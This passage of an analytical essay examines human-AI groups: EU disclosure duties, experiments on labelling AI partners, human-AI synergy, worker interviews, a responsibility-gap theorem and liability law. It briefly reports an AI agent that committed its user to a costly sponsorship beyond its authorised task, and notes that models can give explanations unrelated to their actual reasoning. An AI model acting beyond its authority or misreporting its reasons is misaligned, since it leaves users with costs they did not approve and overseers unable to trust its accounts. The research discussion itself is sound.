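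A credential does not show who wrote an edit, just as verifying Community Notes raters would not show whether they had asked a chatbot. A verified person could leave an agent running on her account overnight. Requiring a credential from everyone who fixes a typo would exclude many people for little benefit. Wikipedia could require credentials only for formal elections, and rely on registered bot accounts and source checks for everyday editing.

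### The duty to disclose in European law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure in some situations. Providers must design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems used in law enforcement.

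This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. EU legislators amended the Act that summer to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, but left this date unchanged. They also gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market a few more months to meet a separate duty in Article 50, to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect.

The duty probably covers an agent designed to comment on a Wikipedia talk page or in the housing committee's group chat, because the agent interacts directly with the people there. The article doesn't mention group discussions, but its wording isn't limited to conversations with one person. Someone who joins the discussion later might miss an announcement at the start, so a label on each comment would be safer. TomWikiAssist disclosed what it was only after editors had flagged its work, which would probably have been too late had the duty applied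 in March.

It's less clear who would have had to comply in that case. The duty falls on the provider, usually the organisation that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. TomWikiAssist combined a company's model with separate agent software and one person's instructions. The person who assembles such an agent and puts it into service might count as its provider, but a regulator would still have to find that person. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to those that Article 50 covers.

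This duty is harder to apply to an agent that edits articles without talking to anyone, since readers don't interact with it. Another part of Article 50 requires organisations and professionals to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This second duty doesn't cover a hobbyist acting in a purely personal capacity.

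Article 50 also requires much less than Wikipedia's bot policy. Labelling a comment "AI" could satisfy the duty to inform people, even if nobody tells them who operates the agent, what it is allowed to do or who will fix its mistakes. The housing committee would have to require those details in its own rules before letting an agent into the chat.

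## Experiments on labelling AI partners and dividing the work

Disclosure rules such as Article 50 require people to be told that they are dealing with an AI but leave them to decide how to respond. To study these responses, researchers have had people play games for money with partners labelled human or AI. Labelling a partner as AI often makes people less cooperative or less generous, and whether this effect fades depends heavily on the game.

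### The cost of an honest label

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each participant played at least 50 rounds with another participant or with a bot. The bot ran a learning algorithm rather than a language model. It rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection.

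About half the participants received true information about their partner, and the rest received false information. Some therefore played with a person they believed to be a bot, and others with a bot they believed to be a person. This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner played.

People cooperated in 46% of their choices with bots and 41% of their choices with other people. But believing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, or roughly five choices in a 50-round game. A bot that passed as human got more cooperation than a real person did, but a bot labelled as a bot got less. Labelled bots matched people only late in the game, after cooperation between people had declined.

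The bias was still present after 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these participants behaved much like those who had received no advice.

The trade-off in the paper's title is that labelling a bot honestly respects the other player but lowers both players' earnings, because it reduces cooperation and people who cooperated more also tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might agree in advance to let bots hide what they are, much as orchestras agree to hold auditions behind a screen. The agreement would have to come in advance because a bot that asked permission each time would reveal that it was a bot. Such a policy would suit a booking service better than a committee, whose members need to know who has a vote.

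### Language models that people could learn about

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging pattern. Its three studies had 975 participants, and most groups contained five "selectors", five human candidates and five bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In each round, a selector had 10 points and met two candidates. She could ask them both one question, such as how much they would give back, and then either keep her points or invest them in one candidate. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the candidate returned the amount they had decided on. The pairings changed every round, so selectors could learn how bots and people generally behaved but could not build a relationship with any one candidate.

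In the first study, bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates. Selectors who didn't know which candidates were bots expected only slightly more from bots (13.7 points) than from people (12.8), because they attributed some of the bots' generous returns to people and some of the people's low returns to bots.

| Study and stage of the game | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
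| --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, no labels, all rounds | 41% | 45% |
| Study 2, labels, first two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Study 2, labels, second half of 10 rounds | 54% | 39% |
| Study 3, no labels, second half of 18 rounds | 50% | 41% |

In the remaining cases the selector kept her points. At first, labels made selectors less likely to choose bots, even though they didn't expect bots to return less than people. After a few rounds, labels made them more likely to choose bots, because they could see which kind of candidate had returned more. In a longer game (last row), selectors came to favour bots even without labels, so part of the labels' effect was to speed up learning. But without labels, selectors estimated less accurately what each kind of candidate would return, and some stopped investing.

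One likely reason the bias faded here and not in 2019 is that selectors could compare bots and people side by side, and the bots were clearly more generous. Players in the 2019 experiment had only one partner, so they could not make that comparison.

The AI's behaviour also matters when its label is visible from the start. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 people play two-player prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner and a short exchange of messages in each round. Some played other people, and others knowingly played language models instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Only the fair agents, which balanced their own interest against the common one, got about as much cooperation as people did. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, but participants cooperated with them about half a standard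 deviation less than with people. Some participants apparently saw unconditional kindness as exploitable. An AI committee member that gives way to everyone may be exploited in the same way, and Anthis and colleagues' least cooperative agents won the most for the people they represented.

### Three players and one pot

In a group, unlike in a two-player game, the others can reach an agreement without you. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied this with 2,234 participants in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The longer players held out, the less the points were worth.

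Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI" and did not know their own label. All the players were human, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label very well but does not show how a language model bargains. Only 9% of participants later said they had doubted that the "AI" players were AI.

In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned £0.73 per round and "Human" players £0.88, a difference of about 18%. "AI" players took part in slightly fewer of the final agreements (83.5% against 88.2%) and received less on average when they did (£0.87 against £1.00). Smaller shares account for 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%. Even when all three players accepted the deal, the "AI" player got less, so a unanimous vote does not prove equal treatment.

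The difference was present from the opening offers. A player labelled "Human" who faced one opponent with each label offered the "Human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Players who were labelled "AI" without knowing it made similar offers. The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labelled "Human" as when two were labelled "AI".

The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. Incentives may explain the contrast with Jiang and colleagues' result. Selectors who avoided bots lost money, which gave them a reason to change their minds, while bargainers who offered an "AI" player too little did not obviously lose anything. In two-player deals, people kept 5.4 points with an "AI" partner and 5.3 with a "Human" one, a difference that could be due to chance.

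Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI players acted independently, and others that the AI might be bargaining on behalf of a person. The gap was £0.16 under the first description and £0.15 under the second, so the description made little difference, although the data can't quite rule out a modest effect. This could disadvantage the resident who sends an AI representative to the housing committee while she is on holiday. If the committee were dividing a repairs budget, her neighbours might offer her flat less because an AI was speaking for it.

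The experiment has some weaknesses. It used a stylised game with no conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States. About a fifth of the people who joined a group dropped out because they timed out, failed the comprehension quiz or chose to leave, and the published counts don't show whether labels affected who left.

People who expect this kind of treatment have a reason to hide their use of AI. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner. When they were unsure, they behaved normally, and they often secretly used the AI themselves. Wikipedia's editors have the same problem with agents, which can lose their accounts by disclosing that they are AI.

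### Where the label made no difference

The penalty can disappear when nobody can see who did what. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had three people and one scripted bot play a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. If all four contributed everything, each would end the round with 150 tokens. If one player kept all her tokens while the others contributed everything, she would end with 212.5 and the others with 112.5 each.

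Some groups saw the bot labelled as a person and others as an AI. The 236 participants contributed about the same amount either way, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens in either direction. People's contributions depended mainly on what they and their group had given in the previous round.

Players saw only the total, so they could not tell whether the AI had been generous. If group members can see which contributions came from the AI, they can learn how reliable it is, as Jiang and colleagues' selectors did, but they can also treat it worse from the start. Pooling the contributions prevents both. This would do no harm in a collection for new bicycle racks, but a committee taking advice on which tenant can afford the rent would probably want to know whose judgment it was relying on.

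Another remedy is to let members respond to one another's behaviour. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, ran a public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with assumed machines, but the gap with assumed humans closed only when players could do both. This can hardly be called accountability, since taking points from a bot imposes nothing on the people who run it. Still, people may find it easier to cooperate with an AI when they can respond to what it does.

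### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

A group may tolerate some friction if adding AI improves its decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to find out whether it does. They made two comparisons, and confusing the two causes much of the misunderstanding about human-AI teams.

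Suppose a resident checking applications makes the right decision 60% of the time and an AI 80%. Together they reach 75%. That is 15 points better than the resident alone, which researchers call *augmentation*. But it is 5 points worse than the AI alone, so the committee would have done better using only the AI. *Synergy* requires the combination to beat the better of the two.

To combine experiments with different scoring systems, the researchers divide each difference by the spread of the scores:

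*g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation*

The measure they use, Hedges' g, is this value with a small correction for sample size, which is left out here. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better of people or AI working alone. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers.

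| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With people alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| With the better of person or AI (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 studies are almost all different from the earlier ones, but they show the same pattern. Even with much more capable AI, teams did not, on average, beat their best member.

One reason for caution is that only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those 171 may not be typical. Comparing the combination with the higher of the human's and the AI's solo scores also biases the result slightly against the combination, because both scores are noisy. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments must have used models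 that were no longer the strongest by late 2026.

Results also varied widely around the average. MIT Sloan reports that in the 2024 data, human-AI combinations did best on tasks where people were better than the AI and on tasks that involved creating something. The 2026 data show a different pattern on the weaker test of whether combinations improved on people alone. Gains were large when the AI was stronger than the person, but the combination had no clear advantage when the person was stronger.

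*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies behind the 2024 figures and suggests that feedback may matter too. Most of those studies did little to help participants learn from experience. Teams tended to do better in studies where participants were told whether their decisions had been right, although this result is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. An explanation can make wrong advice sound reasonable, and people who never learn the outcome can't find out that the advice was wrong.

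### Does dividing the work help?

The boundary argument predicts that a team will do better if people and AI have distinct jobs. *AutoAnalysis* offers some support for this. Teams that divided the labour between the person and the AI showed more augmentation and synergy than teams that didn't.

This compares different experiments, though, and a task that splits neatly may be easier for a team. For example, checking a tenant's income and interviewing her are separate jobs, while deciding whether she would be a good neighbour is harder to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

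Few experiments change the roles and keep everything else the same. Anthis and colleagues came close to this in their comparison of AI representatives, where each participant experienced all three arrangements, but they measured satisfaction and influence and did not test which arrangement led to the best decision. Godazgar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and others that examined AI advisers, coaches and delegates in group negotiation. Both studies vary what the AI does, but neither tests whether a team does better when its members know exactly who does what. The closest test is Prakash's study of DCI, in which removing the four roles did no measurable harm, but that council had no human members.

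A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to design. A hundred five-person committees could each receive the same forty applications and the same AI. Half would get a written list of duties: the AI checks income, two named residents phone referees, and the chair reviews the AI's rejections. The rest would divide the work themselves. The researchers could plant errors in the applications, then count how many each committee missed and how often two people did the same check.

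### People who leave the work to the AI

Adding a member can also lead the others to contribute less. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, describe a 2023 study by Memmert and Tavanapour in which digital agents helped individual participants brainstorm. The participants became free riders and contributed less than people in traditional meetings. Richter and Schwabe give no figures for the drop in their short opinion piece.

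The effect is easy to miss because the group may still end up with more ideas. Suppose five residents usually produce six ideas each for cutting the heating bill, 30 in all. An AI joins and suggests 20, and the residents drop to three each. The list grows to 35, but the residents now contribute 15 ideas instead of 30. The missing ideas might have included one that came from living in the building, such as fixing a boiler room door that never closes.

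People don't always contribute less when working with AI. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, they paid in as much alongside an "AI" as alongside a "human", and volunteers kept writing Community Notes after AI writers arrived. However, paying tokens into a pot takes no effort, and Community Notes writers choose their own posts. Brainstorming may be unusually prone to this drop in effort because nobody expects any particular person to have the next idea. A committee could ask residents to write down their own suggestions before showing them the AI's, which would at least reveal how much they had to offer without help.

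### Explaining a decision you didn't make

Experiments in games last an hour or less, and the participants don't have to face anyone afterwards. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers, who do have to face other people after a decision. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the AI systems they used. The researchers coded the transcripts and compared who made each decision, who could challenge it and who had to explain it.

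The AI had one of three roles, depending on the field. In healthcare it was an *assistant*, which flagged a possible problem on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor decided. In banking it was an *arbiter*, which approved or refused loans, and staff told the customer. In management it was a *manager*, which set shifts or made recommendations that staff normally had to follow.

Doctors wanted help checking the AI. One radiologist, for example, wanted it to warn him when poor image quality might have affected its reading. Experienced doctors preferred brief signals, while trainees needed fuller reasons to learn from, but the systems gave everyone the same information.

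The five bank workers had a different problem, because they had to explain refusals to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. They needed to be able to tell the customer which factors had led to the refusal and what she could change to get a different answer. A loan officer described two similar applicants, one approved and one refused, and could only apologise to the second.

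They also wanted to be able to correct the system. Two branch managers mentioned customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers believed from experience that these customers deserved another look, but the software gave them little opportunity to add the context or change the result. A better explanation would have helped them tell a customer why the bank had made the decision, but it would not have let them correct what they thought was a mistake.

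Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that the worker answers for an outcome that the AI decides. It resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although the interviews don't show that customers blamed the staff unfairly.

Where AI acted as a manager, workers had some freedom to depart from its recommendations, but doing so took effort. One recruiting director said "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Shift workers cared less about any single assignment than about patterns, such as why the same colleague was always at the bar. They also missed talking to human managers, because they could have negotiated exceptions with them.

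Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. Each of the three roles was also studied in only one industry, so we can't tell whether bank staff needed something different because the AI decided or because they work in banks. It would be useful to compare a hospital where the AI decides with a bank where it only advises.

### When people have the final say

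Many of the arrangements in earlier sections depend on a person who can reject what the AI proposes, so it matters a great deal whether that person would notice bad advice. The evidence on this is mostly indirect.

The synergy figures are only a rough guide to how well people review AI advice, because not all of the teams consisted of an adviser and a decision-maker. Suppose the AI judges 80 of 100 applications correctly and the chair 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong about only 6 (20% of 30%), so a chair who always knew which of them to believe would get 94 right. If she always followed the AI, she would get 80. Teams in the experiments did worse, on average, than their better member, which suggests that people often accept advice they should reject, or reject advice they should accept.

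*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares human advisers with a language model, each arguing sometimes for true answers and sometimes for false ones. A record of helpful advice made the model more persuasive, but not the human advisers. True claims had the clearest advantage over false ones when the adviser was human. After the experiment, 94% of those who had talked to the model correctly identified it as AI, so people can recognise an AI adviser without being on guard against it.

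This is a worry for any committee with a good AI. After forty sensible rankings, the chair would have reason to trust the forty-first, and she would usually be right. But the better the AI's record, the less likely she is to be checking when it makes a mistake. The participants answered questions alone, with no colleagues to object. In a group, one sceptical resident might catch the error, or everyone might assume that someone else had checked.

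*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that teams decide in advance when people should form their own judgment before hearing the AI's. A chair who writes down her ranking before seeing the AI's will at least notice where the two differ. If she doesn't have time to do this for all forty applications, she could do it for five chosen at random.

None of these experiments gave a whole group the final say over AI advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Until one does, it is largely a guess how much protection comes from requiring a human to make the final decision.

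### Whom do observers blame?

There is even less evidence here. Wang and colleagues mention in passing, citing earlier work, that people tend to blame machines more than people for mistakes. This is compatible with Elish's claim that a nearby person takes the blame for the machine, although it sounds like the opposite. People might blame an AI acting alone more than a person acting alone for the same mistake, but still blame the person when both are involved.

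Wang and colleagues also surveyed participants on how much *agency* their partners had, meaning the ability to act and to take responsibility for their actions. Participants rated the fair agents about as highly as people, and the cooperative agents higher. People may therefore be quite willing to treat a program as responsible, even though it can't compensate anyone or lose its job. This would benefit an operator who wanted to avoid being held accountable for the program.

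Researchers could test the moral crumple zone directly by describing a wrongly refused housing application and asking observers to divide 100 points of blame among the chair, the AI and its operator. Some observers would read that the chair had an hour to review the file, and others would read that she had one minute. If she got the same blame in both versions, observers would be ignoring how much control she had.

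### The boundary argument's four claims

The experiments mainly bear on the claim that people can judge a contribution better if they know where it came from, and they support it only under certain conditions. The selectors in Jiang and colleagues' study learned faster with labels because they saw the results of their choices and bore the consequences of their prejudices. In the bargaining game, where underpaying an "AI" player had no obvious downside for people, the label led to unequal treatment that persisted through ten rounds. A committee that labels its AI member should therefore also keep a record of how that member's advice turned out.

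The claim that clear roles prevent duplicated and neglected work is supported by an association across many studies, but no study has tested it directly in mixed groups of humans and AI. These experiments also did not test whether identifying people stops anyone from multiplying their votes, because no game let one player enter several agents. That claim depends more on whether the identity checks work than on psychology.

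Holding a person to account is also untested as a way of improving decisions. The interviews with bank staff suggest that the person named to explain a decision should also be able to find out why the AI made it and have the authority to change it. Otherwise, a customer who is refused has someone to complain to, but the complaint achieves little.

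## When responsibility cannot be divided: a theorem and a legal alternative

The boundary argument assumes that a group can settle who answers for what. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove in *The Accountability Horizon* that some groups of people and AI systems cannot do this, however well they design their rules.

The theorem starts from the principle that nobody should bear more responsibility for a result than they could foresee. When people and highly autonomous AI systems keep reacting to one another, nobody can foresee the result very well. The shares of responsibility they can fairly bear may then add up to less than the whole, and the shortfall is a numerical measure of the responsibility gap.

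For example, suppose an AI helps a council official decide on grants for home adaptations, and a wheelchair user doesn't get the ramp she was entitled to. If the official and the AI could each bear at most 40% of the responsibility, at least 20% would belong to nobody.

### Collectives, autonomy and loops

A *human-agent collective* consists of people and AI systems that act in a shared environment. The term is broader than "mixed group" because members need not hold decision rights. The collective's *interaction graph* has an arrow from one member to another if the first member's output can influence the second. A *mixed feedback cycle* is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point and includes at least one person and one AI system.

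Tibebu and Shemtaga measure four kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Autonomy | What it measures | How the grants AI might show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic | How independent the AI's beliefs are of its supervisor's | It relies on records the official hasn't seen |
| Executive | How often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve | It closes files that she would have kept open |
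| Evaluative | How far its goals differ from hers | It tries to save money, while she wants to keep people in their homes |
| Social | How much of its communication with other agents it starts itself | It questions the building inspector's AI without being asked |

Only two of these affect the theorem:

*compound autonomy = executive autonomy × epistemic autonomy*

An AI with values of 0.8 and 0.75 has a compound autonomy of 0.6. Its score stays the same whether it shares its supervisor's goals or works against them.

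### The theorem and its proof

An accountability scheme, in this model, gives every member a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. It has to meet four requirements:

- **Attributability:** a member bears responsibility only if her action changed the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** her share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given her action and what she knew at the time.
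- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum, so the group can't spread responsibility so thinly that it means nothing.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem also rests on three modelling assumptions. Each AI's behaviour is a mixture of what a person would have it do and what it does on its own. A member can foresee an outcome to some extent if and only if she affects it. Finally, reactions around every loop die down, so the group settles into a stable pattern.

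Now suppose the graph contains a mixed feedback cycle. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such cycle, and let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI system in a mixed cycle. The theorem states that if

*Λ > 1 − 1/n*

then no scheme meets all four requirements for every type of outcome. The threshold, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon, is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

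The proof begins with an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect. By attributability, everyone else's share is zero.

The next step of the proof limits what each member of the loop can foresee. In the grants example, 20% of the AI's behaviour follows the official's wishes, so she can predict it. The other 80% is the AI's own, and she can predict only a quarter of that, because the AI's epistemic autonomy is 0.75. In total, she can predict 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 of its behaviour, which equals 1 − Λ. The proof applies the same limit to every member, including the AI, on the grounds that each must predict how the others will react.

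By the foreseeability bound, no share can then exceed 0.4. Two members can bear at most 0.8 between them, but completeness requires 1. In general,

*unassigned share = 1 − n × (1 − Λ)*

whenever this is positive. Non-vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.

### One-way advice and a loop

Suppose the grants AI scores the applications overnight and the official decides on them in the morning. The AI receives no information about her decisions during that round, so the graph has one arrow, from the AI to the official, and no path back. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, however autonomous the AI is.

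Now suppose the AI revises its scores and summaries as she works. It detects that she overturns refusals when a doctor's letter is at the top of the file, so it starts putting those letters first. She finds the files easier to follow and reads less of each one, and the AI adapts to that too. The official and the AI now form a mixed loop of two.

| Arrangement | AI's compound autonomy | Threshold | Most that both can bear | Unassigned |
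| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-way advice | 0.6 | None | No limit from the theorem | None from the theorem |
| Loop | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Loop, with executive autonomy cut to 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 |

The difference between the first two arrangements depends partly on the period under study. If the council retrains the AI every year on the official's decisions, a loop exists over several years but not within a single round.

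Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three larger examples, and none crosses the threshold. A hospital system has a Λ of 0.175 against a threshold of 0.67. A group of traders and trading agents comes close, at 0.62 against 0.67. In the third example, officials review everything that four AI systems produce, so there is no loop. Only a hypothetical, more autonomous version of the trading system exceeds the threshold, with 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

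### What the simulations add

Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random networks of five people and five AI systems. Every network below the threshold had an unassigned share of zero, and every network above it had a positive one. The formula for the unassigned share is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold, so this result shows only that the code follows the formula. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model fits real systems, which would require measuring the autonomy of AI agents in use.

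Another simulation's result is harder to accept. It used networks of three people and two highly autonomous AI systems, and reportedly only 6.9% were above the threshold when the minimum share was very small. If each possible arrow is present half the time, about 82% of these networks contain a loop between one person and one AI system, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Both AI systems exceed 0.5 in about 74% of draws, so at least 60% of the networks should be above the threshold. The simulation that was run must therefore differ from the one the paper describes.

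### Does the proof hold?

The proof's limit on foresight has a more serious problem. Suppose the grants office can only approve or refuse, and both results are equally likely as far as the official and the AI can tell. An official who can't predict the AI at all still gives a refusal a probability of 0.5, which is above the supposed limit of 0.4. She and the AI could then each take half the responsibility and meet all four requirements. A calculation in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's initial probability, but the theorem's limit omits it. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the outcome was unlikely from the start.

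That assumption would create a different problem, because rare harms would leave responsibility unassigned in almost any group, including the one-way arrangement that Tibebu and Shemtaga consider always governable. For example, a driver who reads a message at the wheel may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a cyclist. If she hit one, she could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility under the foreseeability bound, even though the accident involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is often untrue of rare accidents.

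Negligence law treats foresight differently. The test is whether someone took reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and even a small risk can require a precaution if the harm would be serious and the precaution is easy to take.

Foreseeability also depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. Overnight, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He could hardly have predicted that deal, but he might have foreseen that an agent negotiating unsupervised could promise too much. Yao accepts that such general foresight helps establish a duty of care, but finds that it doesn't settle how to divide fault between the user and the developer. To divide it, Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its authorised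 task.

The model also assigns no share of responsibility to the operator that wrote an AI's instructions, unless the operator is itself a member of the loop, because it treats each AI's way of choosing actions as fixed. In practice, the operator can change the instructions or switch the AI off. Λ is also an unreliable guide to how predictable a group is. It is the lowest value in any mixed loop, so adding one scheduling program that reliably follows instructions could bring the group below the threshold without making the other AI systems any easier to predict.

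The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that feedback makes results harder to foresee, and that schemes that make responsibility depend on exact foresight will work poorly for such results. I wouldn't use the threshold to certify a real system.

### Making someone answer without dividing the blame

Courts can already make someone pay for more of a harm than they caused or foresaw. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%. Under *proportionate liability*, A owes $1,000 and B owes $98,000. If B is bankrupt, the victim may get only $1,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can recover the full $99,000 from A.

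*Strict liability* makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if nobody proves the manufacturer was careless. Under *employer liability*, which lawyers call vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

| Rule | Who can have to pay | Which of the theorem's requirements it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
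| Proportionate liability | Each defendant, for its own share | None, so some of the loss may go unpaid |
| Joint and several liability | Any defendant partly at fault, for the whole award | The limit on each share, and the rule that shares add up to 1 |
| Strict liability | The manufacturer | The foreseeability bound |
| Employer liability | The employer, for the employee's whole share | The foreseeability bound, and any need for the employer to have caused the harm itself |

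These rules don't refute the theorem, since each of the last three drops something it requires. Tibebu and Shemtaga allow for this by saying that a group can have any two of high autonomy, limits based on causation and foresight, and complete allocation, but not all three. In their example of dropping the limits, the group names one human overseer who may have had no effect on the outcome, which would put that person in Elish's moral crumple zone. The law's choice of a company is easier to defend because a company can buy insurance, spread the cost among its customers and change the product, which a junior official usually can't.

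Responsibility may also be divided later, between the defendants. In England, a hospital trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic AI could be liable to a patient for a fault in it, even if the trust took all reasonable steps. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, which summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, adds that the trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The patient's claim doesn't depend on the trust and the developer first settling their shares.

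It is less clear that an AI's operator is liable in the way an employer is. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an AI can't enter a legal agency relationship, because this requires consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons. Employer liability also traditionally depends on control, which an AI's autonomy obscures. A court or legislature could still treat the operator like an employer, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this would stop companies from using an AI's "autonomy" to avoid liability.

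Their experiment suggests why it matters where the AI's share goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it. Part of this was everyone's share growing in proportion, but in 26 of 95 verdicts the victim's or user's share grew by more than that.

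One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. On a loss of $100,000, the victim's award would be $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share. If the user had no money, the victim would collect only $30,000 of the $75,000 under proportionate liability, but all of it under joint liability. Joint liability therefore protects her from a user who can't pay, but not from jurors who shift the AI's blame onto her.

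Telling participants about joint liability and similar rules rarely moved their verdicts across the threshold where a rule took effect. However, participants judged short written cases individually, whereas a real jury would hear evidence and deliberate.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the section doesn't determine who is liable. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the EU goes further, with strict liability for AI products released from 9 December 2026.

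English law may work in the opposite direction from the theorem, in which more autonomy reduces the responsibility that anyone can bear. Out-Law News' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UK taskforce expects that the more an AI can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable.

### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

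Liability rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at what people should settle beforehand when their delegate knows more than they do and may not share their aims. American legislators and judges already face this problem with expert government agencies. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but the lessons would also apply to the grants office.

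Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be extremely explicit when it delegates "major questions". By analogy, the council could tell its AI to prioritize adaptations that prevent falls, but it couldn't just tell the AI to spend the budget well. A decision to stop funding ramps altogether would need the council's explicit approval.

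There are also limits to what people may delegate. Caputo suggests that people might reserve for themselves the design of critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous military AI, or at least keep close control over them. He is more willing to let an AI propose when a company should run a comprehensive safety evaluation, and an accountable person might then accept or reject the proposal. An AI could also distribute a company's budget for testing the company's own systems if it explained its choices and people approved very large shifts.

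The limits do little to constrain a delegate that can interpret them for itself. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of the laws that give them their powers. The grants AI likewise shouldn't make the final decision on whether a case falls within its authority.

Once an agency has decided, judges can review its reasons even if they lack the expertise to judge the result. In "hard look" review, judges check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, rather than a justification invented afterwards. An official could check in the same way whether the AI had considered a doctor's letter and explained why it recommended refusal.

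This check is weaker for an AI than it may appear, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that studying models' internal workings and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually provide more assurance than courts get from human agencies. Until then, the official can check the reasons against the file but cannot tell whether they produced the recommendation.

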